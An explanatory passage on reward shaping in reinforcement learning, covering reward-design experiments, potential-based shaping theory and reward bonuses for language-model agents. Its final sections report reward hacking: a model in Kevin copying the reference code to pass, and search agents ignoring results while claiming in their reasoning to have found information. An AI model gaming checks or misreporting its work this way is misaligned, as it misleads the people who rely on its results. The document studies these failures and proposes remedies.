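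To test this, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to return to the water. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The task reward is 1 on every step when the agent isn't hungry, and a designer can add a bonus for not being thirsty, since drinking is a necessary sub-skill.

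Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents on each and counting the steps on which they weren't hungry. They then changed the discount factor or the step size, trained again, and compared the two rankings of the rewards. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward scored several times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

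Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, as it did for the hopping agent, so part of this result doesn't reflect how well an algorithm learns. But the correlation was just as low, at 0.11, for the step size, which affects only learning.

The rankings also changed with the algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested each of 107 rewards that people had written for the task with four algorithms. The correlation between rankings was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth. With one of these rewards, agents trained with DDQN spent 232,055 steps not hungry over 5,000 episodes, while agents trained with A2C spent 107 steps. The researchers had picked this reward for its large gap, so they ran the comparison 30 more times and found a smaller but still clear gap.

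### What thirty experts did

Most of the 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people each had an hour to train the best agent they could. All had training in reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and talked through their decisions as they worked. They knew the ten best would win a $10 bonus. Every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward.

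For 16 of the 30 final rewards, the policy that earned the most reward failed at the task in at least some layouts. One participant's reward gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and −0.05 for being both. This works when the food is near the water but fails when they are in opposite corners. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but rarely thirsty, and by a rough calculation earns about 0.45 per step. With food three steps away, going to eat and returning when thirsty earns about 0.62 per step. With food nine steps away, the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives on about six trips out of ten. The same policy then earns only about 0.39 per step, so the agent does better to stay at the water and never eat.

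As with the bonus for holding the key, the designer gave each state a reward that was sensible by itself but didn't work out how much the agent could collect by staying there. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

They also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence than the computer experiments. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode. The comparison also ignored the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, so a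 reward could count as overfitted even if it was the right choice for that participant's own agent.

Someone has to pick the examples for Knox and colleagues' comparison of good and bad drives. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the idea into a score that measures how well a reward's ranking of different sets of behaviour agrees with a person's. The score is unreliable if the person's stated preferences are, and a designer who thinks state by state could make the same mistake when stating preferences as when writing the reward, and so approve a bad one.

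### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), a language model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate rewards as code. Software trains an agent on each candidate and selects the best. The language model then receives statistics on that run, including how much each part of the reward contributed, and writes new candidates. Repeating this cycle several times replaces the designer's tuning with a much larger search, but the language model is never shown what the agent did.

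In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead. The benchmark's success test checks where the package ends up, so a throw counts as a delivery and can look the same as a careful push in the statistics.

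Lee and colleagues' own method, RDA, adds a model that can interpret video. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks and uses recordings of each trained agent to score every subtask from 0 to 1, with a written explanation. It then revises both the subtasks and the code.

On the package task, an early RDA reward made the humanoid lean on the box and push it with its torso. The box reached the target every time, but according to the video model's feedback, the hands barely touched it and the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for hand contact. The revised code calculated a contact score for each hand and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower score. A humanoid that pushes with its torso or with only one hand now gets no reward for moving the box. This corrects the contact test, which had given some credit for touching the box with one hand. It also corrects the weighting,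 because the agent can no longer make up for poor contact by moving the box faster.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA and Eureka with human-written rewards on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. *Success* is the share of episodes that pass the benchmark's test. *Alignment* is the score from 0 to 1 that GPT-4.1 gave videos of the trained agents for how closely the agents followed the instruction.

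| Reward | ManiSkill, success | ManiSkill, alignment | HumanoidBench, success | HumanoidBench, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Human-written, success only | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher HumanoidBench scores for human-written rewards, 0.08 for success and 0.25 for alignment, but the ranking stays the same. On the tabletop tasks, RDA and Eureka did about equally well, except that only RDA's rewards taught the robot to plug in a charger. On the whole-body tasks, RDA followed the instructions more closely than Eureka but succeeded less often.

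To find the source of RDA's advantage, Lee and colleagues added its parts to Eureka one at a time on the package and charger tasks. Continuing from the best agent of the previous round helped a little. The video analysis helped most, raising alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but hardly affected alignment. With one candidate reward per round instead of eight, RDA's success on these tasks fell to 0.20, but each extra candidate requires a full training run.

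The alignment scores are probably biased towards RDA. RDA chooses among rewards by having one model judge videos against the instruction, and another model produces the final score in nearly the same way. Eureka doesn't optimise for this judgement. The comparison with human-designed rewards is also uneven, because HumanoidBench has no written instructions. Lee and colleagues wrote their own, which the designers of the benchmark's rewards couldn't have taken into account. The low success rate of the human-designed rewards doesn't depend on the wording, though.

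RDA's lower success on the whole-body tasks comes partly from conflicts between bonuses. In a basketball task, the humanoid must catch a ball and then throw it into a basket. Lee and colleagues consistently found that the rewards for catching discouraged it from trying to throw, much as Popov and colleagues' arm held on to its brick. They suggest telling the agent which subtask it is working on so it can explore each separately, but leave this for future work.

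## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Most of the faults described so far depend on how large a bonus is compared with the task reward. With one kind of bonus, the size makes no difference to which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a score, the *potential* Φ(s), and the agent receives the discounted score of the new state s′ minus the score of the old one:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

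In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a *potential-based shaping* bonus preserves the best policies, whatever scores the designer assigns to states.

### The hop that earns nothing

In the level with the key, the gap and the door, let Φ be 1 everywhere beyond the gap and 0 everywhere else, including at the door. With γ at 0.95, jumping forward over the gap earns a bonus of 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and going back earns 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. The loss comes one step after the jump, so it is discounted to −0.95 and cancels the gain. An agent that goes back and forth forever therefore has a return of 0.

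An agent that goes to the door gets these bonuses on the way:

| Step | Bonus | Counted from the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Jump the gap | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| First step beyond the gap | −0.05 | −0.048 |
| Second step beyond the gap | −0.05 | −0.045 |
| Enter the door | −1 | −0.857 |

These also add up to zero, so finishing is worth 8.57, the same as with no bonus. In effect, the agent gains a point when it crosses the gap, loses 0.05 points for every step it stays on the far side, and loses the original point when it leaves.

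Even a much larger score leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ is 20 beyond the gap, the agent's reward for entering the door is 10 − 20 = −10. Each step it waits outside gives a reward of −0.05 × 20 = −1, and waiting forever has a return of −20. Entering is still better by 10, the door's own reward.

### The proof

Let Q(s, a) now be the true return that an entry in the Q-learning table estimates. It satisfies

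Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ × best Q in s′]

where the average covers the states that the action may lead to. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (best Q in s′ − Φ(s′))]

Now write Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The line becomes

Q′(s, a) = average of [R + F + γ × best Q′ in s′]

This is the original equation with R + F in place of R, so Q′ gives the true returns in the task with the bonus. Φ(s) depends only on the state, so the bonus lowers the return of every action in a state by the same amount and doesn't change which action is best.

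On the far side of the gap, for example, walking on without the bonus is worth 9.03 and turning back is worth 8.15. With the bonus and Φ at 1, they are worth 8.03 and 7.15, so the difference is still 0.88.

Klassen, whose slides give this proof, adds that the same subtraction works for any policy, not only the best one. A policy that comes close to the best return with the bonus therefore comes equally close without it. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

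### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. Parr (2024) restates the result in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, saying that every bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. The plain jump bonus of 0.5 does no harm in the current level. If the door were worth 5, though, the agent would earn 5.13 by hopping and only 4.79 by finishing, so the same bonus would change the best policy. A designer who knows the door's reward can check that finishing still earns more than hopping and keep the plain bonus, but one who doesn't can rely only on the potential-based form. More reward changes are safe when the task is already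 known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set.

Rewards written by language models usually don't meet the theorem's conditions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards omit the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

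### Counting flags

Ng, Harada and Russell tested a score that rewards sub-tasks. As Klassen describes it, the agent moves around a grid, has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then has to reach a goal. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. A move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The state includes the number of flags the agent has picked up, which lets the score depend on it:

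Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

Here n is the number of flags collected so far, and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. There are five stages, counting the goal, and the 0.5 is included because an agent is on average about halfway through its current stage. The score is a rough estimate of the steps remaining.

If t is 40, the score starts at −36. Each flag raises it by 8, to −4 after the fourth, and reaching the goal raises it to 0. The agent therefore gets 8 for each flag and 4 for the goal, much as it would with ordinary sub-skill bonuses. But these bonuses total 36 in every completed episode, however long the route, so they can't make one route to the goal better than another. The optional item in the level was different because an agent could finish with or without it. With a potential-based bonus, the agent would have to give back the bonus for the item at the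 door. ELLA similarly subtracts its bonuses after a success.

Ng, Harada and Russell report substantial reductions in learning time. They plot learning curves for this simple score, a more finely tuned one, and no bonus. They also tested a grid with no flags, where the score was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since a move makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress. They tried this score at full size and at half size.

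A recent variant handles stages that the agent can't observe reliably. A *reward machine* is a diagram of a task's stages and the events that lead from one to the next, and designers often attach a score to each stage. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) calculates the bonus from the average score of the stages the agent might be in, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose having the key scores 1 and not having it scores 0. If new evidence raises the probability that the agent has the key from 0.2 to 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.95, the bonus is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.56. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, a later penalty offsets the bonus.

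### Why the score must be zero at the end

The agent repays its score only if something makes it do so before the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which nothing does. From a state with a score of 0, the agent can take one action that ends the episode with no reward in a state with a score of 1,000. Another action ends it with a reward of 100 in a state with a score of 10. The returns with the bonus are

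wrong action: 1,000γ

right action: 100 + 10γ

The wrong action wins whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use.

Adding up the bonuses over an episode of N steps shows where the fault lies. Every score in the middle of the episode appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel, which leaves

return with the bonus = return without it + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

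The agent can't affect the score of its starting state, but its actions determine which state it ends in. Grześ therefore counts the score as zero in whichever state an episode stops. He had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the last step, but found that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also have different scores.

His rule applies to episodes that end because time runs out. Suppose the level has a 100-step limit and no discounting, and Φ is 20 beyond the gap. An agent that jumps the gap and then waits for time to run out keeps the 20 points, while one that enters the door loses them and ends up with 10. If Φ is set to zero when time runs out, the waiting agent also loses the 20 points and ends up with nothing.

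When the scores are negative, as they are when the designer uses minus the distance to the goal, the zero at the end means that any ending raises the score, even a fatal one. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) test this in a small grid world where a line of lava crosses the agent's path. The score is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway along, stepping into the lava brings a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brings only about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the lava is never part of the best policy. But the theorem gives no protection against accidents while the agent is still learning this, and in their tests this score more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training.

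### A choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that keep their estimates in a table. One starts with an ordinary table and receives the bonus. The other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The paper shows that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

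For example, suppose both agents learn the level with a step size of 0.1, and the table of the agent with the bonus starts at zero. That agent receives 0.95 for its first jump, so its entry for jumping becomes 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The other agent receives nothing for the jump, but its entries beyond the gap start at 1, so its entry for jumping also becomes 0.1 × (0 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.095. If each agent then steps back, its entry for doing so falls by about 0.09, from 0 to −0.09 for the first agent and from 1 to 0.91 for the second.

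Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the actions' order or the gaps between their values. Most common ways of choosing an action depend only on those gaps, including taking the best one and occasionally picking at random, so the two agents behave alike. A potential-based bonus gives the agent a head start without changing its goal. Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge into the initial value estimates has the same effect, and Wiewiora recommends doing that directly when the agent uses a table. A neural network has no such table for a designer to fill in, so the bonus remains useful there.

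A head start can also run out. The agent's estimate for the far side of the gap starts at 1, and every visit that doesn't lead to the door lowers it, as in the fall from 1 to 0.91. If the door is too hard to find, the estimate drops close to 0, and the agent has no more reason to jump than it would without the head start. The plain jump bonus of 0.5 never fades, so it keeps bringing the agent across the gap, but it can also keep the agent hopping.

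### How good the score has to be

The theorem holds for any score, but the choice of score affects how fast the agent learns. Ideally, Φ(s) is the true value of each state under the best policy. In the level, those values are 8.57 at the edge of the gap, then 9.03, 9.5 and 10 on the way to the door. The agent's total reward is then 0 for every correct step, including the last, where it gets 10 for the door and the bonus subtracts 10. Stepping back over the gap brings 0.95 × 8.57 − 9.03, or about −0.88, which is exactly how much discounted reward the agent loses by the mistake. Each action's immediate reward now measures how good the action is, so the agent no longer has to look ahead.

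Marklund and colleagues warned against adding these same values directly to the reward, but using them as a potential does no harm. However, a designer doesn't know the values in advance and has to guess them.

Poorly chosen starting values slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if they are below the true values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent abandons each state in turn after finding it worse than estimated. So a designer who isn't sure should probably guess high.

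Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how much the choice matters when the best route isn't a straight line. One of their tasks, LavaCrossing, is a 9-by-9 grid crossed by a line of lava with a single safe opening. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around it, and it earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, with less for slower runs. They fixed the conditions and statistical tests in advance, then trained the agent with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, for 160 runs in all.

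| Added reward | Result in LavaCrossing |
|---|---|
| None | Comparison for the others |
| Minus the straight-line distance, as a potential | No detectable difference from no bonus |
| Minus the length of the shortest safe path, as a potential | Faster learning with both sizes of view |
| Reward for progress, with no loss for moving back | No agent learned the task in 20 runs across the experiments |

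The straight-line score points the agent towards the lava and the path score points it towards the opening, but neither changes which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell's grids had no walls, so this problem didn't arise, because a distance that ignored walls was also the length of the shortest path.

The reward for progress alone failed because an agent could collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that this loop earns a discounted total of about 2.0, which is similar in size to the return for reaching the goal.

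Even the path score failed in some runs of an easier task, where a wall replaced the lava and the agent had the smaller view. Those agents got stuck in loops and never learned to reach the goal. The negative scores may have contributed, because they give a small bonus for standing still, 0.01 per step near the start. Over a full episode of 324 steps, this adds up to as much as 3.24 before discounting, while an agent that reaches the goal quickly collects about 0.1. With discounting, the total is the same for both. But PPO learns from rescaled rewards and estimates over short stretches, where the difference might matter. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised all the scores by 1, which turned the bonus for standing still into a small penalty. The agents still got stuck in loops, so the bonus can't be the only cause.

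The scores can also come from software. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets them from a model that interprets images, and they improve during training. The model's mistakes can slow learning, but they can't make a bad policy the best one. The paper relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the scores can change over time without changing which policy is best. When the agent leaves a state, the bonus must subtract the score that state had on arrival, not its current score. If the far side of the gap scores 1 when the agent arrives but only 0.5 when it steps back, subtracting 0.5 would leave the agent with a net bonus for crossing and returning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats the effect of such changes on the stability of learning as an open question.

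*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments, where the true potentials are unknown, and that designers therefore give up the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. But that guarantee doesn't require the true potentials, and a poor guess only slows learning. If the guess is so poor that the agent learns nothing, a designer may reasonably prefer a bonus that helps it learn, even at the risk of changing the best policy.

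### A test on a humanoid robot

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared plain and potential-based bonuses on a simulated humanoid that learned to run at a commanded speed and direction. The basic reward already gave feedback at every step and included penalties for jerky movement and heavy use of the motors. Three more bonuses rewarded keeping the body upright, holding it 0.6 metres above the ground, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. One set of agents received each bonus at every step, according to how well the humanoid met the condition. Another set received only the change in that bonus from one step to the next, with the bonus function serving as the potential.

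All the agents learned to run about equally well within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based bonuses brought slightly higher returns slightly sooner, which Jeon and colleagues call a marginal gain. They had a larger effect on consistency between runs. Over ten runs of each kind, the variance of the result was 0.95 with potential-based bonuses, 1.91 with plain ones and 2.03 with the basic reward alone.

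They then varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Large weights on the plain bonuses made the robot run worse in order to satisfy the bonus's condition. The bonus for staying upright did the most harm, since a runner has to lean into turns. Performance changed far less with potential-based bonuses. The comparison isn't quite even, because the tuned weight for staying upright was 5 in plain form and 1 in potential-based form, so the largest weights tested were 50 and 10. But a plain bonus of 50 on every step would be much larger than the reward of 10 for matching the commanded speed, while a potential-based bonus averages out to almost nothing once the robot is running steadily.

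The robot's height is a small example of this. Its body stayed at an average of 0.596 metres with the plain bonus, close to the target of 0.6, and at 0.639 with the potential-based bonus. The designers had only guessed that 0.6 was a good height, and the potential-based bonus let the agent depart from that guess. With the basic reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, which both kinds of bonus corrected. Jeon and colleagues think the robot learned this gait early because it prevents falls, and then never dropped it. A potential-based bonus can help with such a habit because it changes which policies the agent tries first, while leaving the best policy unchanged.

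Strictly speaking, their bonuses didn't meet the conditions of the theorem. Training was unstable when they used the discount factor of 0.99 in the bonus, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 elsewhere in training. The bonus is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals the correct bonus plus 0.01 × Φ(s′), an extra state bonus of 1 per cent of the score. The upright score is at most 1 and has a weight of 1, so the extra bonus is at most 0.01 per step against 10 for speed, too little to matter here. It could matter a great deal in a task with a rare reward at the end.

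### Requiring improvement instead

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that preserving the best policy is the wrong thing to ask for. Designers add bonuses to get a better policy out of a limited amount of training, and the theorem doesn't promise one. Their method, HEPO, trains a policy on the sum of the task reward and the bonuses, but requires it to do at least as well at the task as a policy trained on the bonuses alone:

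maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the expected return from the task reward, and H is the expected return from the bonuses. π is the policy the designer wants, and π_H is a second policy that learns only from the bonuses.

HEPO trains both policies at once. In each round, each policy collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it. The main policy learns from (1 + α) × task reward + bonuses. HEPO adjusts α during training, so the designer no longer has to find a fixed weight. If the main policy is doing worse at the task than π_H, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If it is doing better, α falls and the bonuses have more influence.

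Lee, Hong and Agrawal tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym collection and 20 that require two hands, with five runs of each method. Experts had heavily tuned the bonuses for these tasks. In the scores below, 0 is the result of random behaviour and 1 is the result of training on the bonuses alone. The averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| What the agent learned from | Task score |
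|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.17 |
| Bonuses alone | 0.98 |
| Sum of task reward and bonuses | 0.84 |
| Task reward and potential-based bonuses | 0.02 |
| HuRL, which changes the weight of the bonuses during training | 0.70 |
| EIPO, which must match a policy trained on the task reward alone | 0.27 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

On a given task, HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating a policy trained on the bonuses alone. The difference between HEPO and EIPO comes largely from the policy each has to match. EIPO only has to match a policy trained on the task reward alone, which is very weak on these tasks.

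The potential-based bonuses did worse than no bonuses at all. A poor result after limited training doesn't contradict a theorem about the best policy, though Lee, Hong and Agrawal conclude from it that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. Their choice of potential also matters. They used the bonus for each step, so the agent received the discounted bonus of the new step minus that of the old one. A bonus for being near a handle is a poor guide to how much reward lies ahead, and may be a very bad estimate of value. Jeon and colleagues converted bonuses in the same way without harm, but their robot already had a dense reward to learn from. The result shows that designers can't assume existing bonuses will still work once converted into potentials, but it leaves open how a carefully chosen potential would have done.

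A further test used worse bonuses. Twelve graduate students with varying robotics experience each wrote a reward for opening a cabinet with a robot arm. They had little time but could watch the results and revise. Half used HEPO and half used ordinary PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one method. Lee, Hong and Agrawal then trained new agents on all twelve final rewards. On a similar scale, where 1 is the result with the experts' reward, HEPO averaged 0.94, training on the students' bonuses alone averaged 0.44, and HuRL and potential-based bonuses both averaged 0.00.

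HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards, although it scored only 0.07 with one of those nine. It was most useful when the parts of a reward were sensible but badly weighted. One student gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1, where the experts used 7.5. With that reward, the bonuses alone scored 0.30 and HEPO scored 1.68. Two other students got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO scored 0 with both of their rewards.

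HEPO also has no guarantee of reaching the best policy, as its designers say, and its constraint can be too weak to stop a loop if training on the bonuses alone produces a poor policy. With a plain jump bonus of 1 in the level, a policy trained on the bonus alone hops forever and never enters the door. Its task return is 0, so every policy does at least as well and meets the constraint. Hopping is still the solution to HEPO's problem because it has the higher sum of task reward and bonuses, 10.26 against 9.57.

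### Scores for what the agent has learned

A potential over states can't express that an agent has already explored a corridor or has never climbed this far before. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory to bonuses that depend on such history by treating the agent's whole experience as part of its state. A task described this way is a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP. The analysis then covers how much a bonus helps an agent that is still learning, as well as which final policy it favours.

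The value of an agent's situation can be divided into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what its present position would be worth if it had learned nothing. The *value of information* is what its experience adds to that. An agent that has searched an empty part of a maze has found no reward, but its situation has improved because it has less left to search. Bonuses for reaching a subgoal or controlling a ball mostly signal opportunity, and novelty bonuses signal information. A bonus misleads an agent when it tracks neither kind of value. The standard example is an agent that earns a bonus for unpredictable images and settles in front of a television showing random channels, which it can watch forever without learning anything useful.

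Lidayan and colleagues prove that a potential over histories preserves the best way of learning in *meta-learning*, where an outer program trains an agent to learn well across many tasks. They tested this with two levers, one that pays out 90 per cent of the time and one that pays out 10 per cent. The agent has ten pulls and doesn't know which lever is which. Early in training, agents switched levers too much, so the researchers rewarded pulls of whichever lever had paid out first. As a plain bonus, this reward produced agents that stuck with that lever even when it was the worse one. When they gave it as a potential instead, it sped up training and still led to the best strategy.

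For an ordinary agent learning a single task, the theorem also requires that the score have an upper limit and never fall during training. One example is the number of different levers an agent has tried out of 100. Eventually such a score has almost no room left to rise, and from then on the best policy with the bonus is nearly the best policy without it. The theorem doesn't give a limit on how long this takes.

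Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows why the history can matter. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up to the goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with PPO and three bonuses based on the car's distance from the lowest point.

With a plain bonus for distance, the car climbed further up the slopes early on, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the bonuses. With distance as an ordinary potential, the best policy didn't change, but the agent learned no better than with no bonus. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this was because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back, and it has to roll back to gain speed. The third bonus used the greatest distance the car had reached during training,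 smoothed so that a single lucky climb didn't count in full. The agent then lost no bonus when the car rolled back and got no new bonus for repeating an old climb. Agents with this bonus learned to reach the goal sooner than agents without it, and didn't later learn to avoid the goal.

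## Step bonuses in training language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it works as an agent, it writes some of this text as commands to tools such as a search engine or a terminal, and reads the results before writing more. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, equivalent to an episode in reinforcement learning. The task reward is usually an *outcome reward* for the final result, such as a correct answer or a repaired program that passes its tests. Many designers add *process rewards* for intermediate steps. In this setting, sub-skill bonuses are small rewards for writing in the required format, calling a tool correctly or finishing a stage of the work.

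*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple design of this kind. The first model, R1-Zero, earned one reward for a correct answer to a maths, coding or logic problem and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning between the right markers. When DeepSeek later trained a second model, R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This bonus made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it to make the reasoning easier to read.

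When correctness and format have equal weight, a wrong answer in the right format earns half of the full reward. This doesn't seem to have held R1-Zero back, probably because of its training method. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

### How GRPO weighs a bonus

R1-Zero learned through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method that Çağatan and Zhao used in the boat race. It works in four steps:

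1. The model makes several runs at the same problem. R1-Zero made 16.
2. Software calculates a reward for each run.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average. The result is the run's *advantage*.
4. Training makes the tokens in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. Limits on each update keep the policy from changing too quickly.

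When every run collects a bonus, it raises each run's reward and the average reward by the same amount, so it cancels out when the average is subtracted. Once R1-Zero had learned to use the markers every time, the format reward no longer affected training. The jump bonus in the Q-learning example does not cancel out this way, so it keeps affecting training.

A bonus that only some runs in a group collect affects training, and the size of its effect depends on the other runs' rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and calling a search tool earns 0.1. In a group of 16 runs, four are correct, and two of the correct runs and six of the wrong ones call the tool. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.44, so a correct answer raises a run's advantage by 2.29 and a tool call raises it by 0.23, a tenth as much, as the designer intended.

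GRPO reinforces a rewarded run more strongly when fewer runs earn the reward. If 8 of 16 runs earn a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, each successful run has an advantage of 1. If only one run earns it, that run has an advantage of 3.87. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write programs for graphics chips that would replace a reference version written in the software library PyTorch. A small model often copied or called the reference version instead. When no honest attempt worked, the cheating runs were likely to be the only ones with a positive reward, so GRPO reinforced them disproportionately.

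The researchers switched to a more capable model, which succeeded honestly more often. On tasks that required combining several operations, it still combined only the simple ones and used PyTorch for the operations most worth improving. The researchers then gave no reward to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

### Searching without using the results

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that checking only the final answer encourages models to guess, invent reasoning or misuse tools. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, study one such problem in agents that answer questions by searching for information. They call it *tool-call hacking*. The agent calls search tools in the correct format and earns a high reward, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. These agents commonly train on

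reward = λ × format reward + (1 − λ) × answer reward

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. An agent that searches, ignores the results and guesses correctly earns as much as one that reads them. Ma and colleagues argue that search tools are especially vulnerable because nothing visibly fails when an agent ignores a search result, whereas a program with a mistake in it often crashes or prints a wrong value.

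They trained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, on these two rewards and gave it more sources of information than it originally had. Of its tool calls, 94.6 per cent went to web search, which returns titles and short extracts, and only 3.2 per cent to the browser, which reads whole pages. This is a narrow habit, but it doesn't prove that the agent was guessing, since an extract can contain the answer. The habit also did only modest damage. Across seven sets of questions, with a language model judging the answers, the agent scored an average of 60.2, compared with 61.8 for the original version with fewer tools.

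In a second, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote in its reasoning that it had found the information, and moved on to the next question. They report seeing this consistently, but they show only one example and don't measure how often the agent guesses its final answers.

The proposed remedy, Proof-of-Use, adds process rewards. Each search result has an ID, and the model has to mark the results as helpful or not and cite the ones it will use before reasoning about them. The reward is 1 for a valid citation and -1 for an invalid one. Proof-of-Use averages this reward over the steps of a run, so an agent can't raise it by searching more often.

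An agent could still cite results at random, so the software sometimes replaces the cited text with something irrelevant and checks whether the agent becomes less likely to mark the result as helpful. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.7. A third reward depends on how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. Early in training, this reward counts for more than whether the answer is correct, but correctness gains weight as the agent improves.

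Proof-of-Use scored 67.4 on average. When Ma and colleagues removed the reward for supporting evidence, training became unstable and often collapsed. In a test on biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered Proof-of-Use's only from 45.6 to 43.9.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Proof-of-Use was first trained on examples written by GPT-5, and the comparison agent apparently wasn't, although training on those examples alone produced a score of only 41.9. Proof-of-Use also came second on three of the seven sets when answers were scored by word overlap with the correct answer. Its rewards create a new incentive to search. An agent that already knows the answer gets more reward by looking it up first, because answering immediately gets nothing for citations or evidence.

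### Models that score each step

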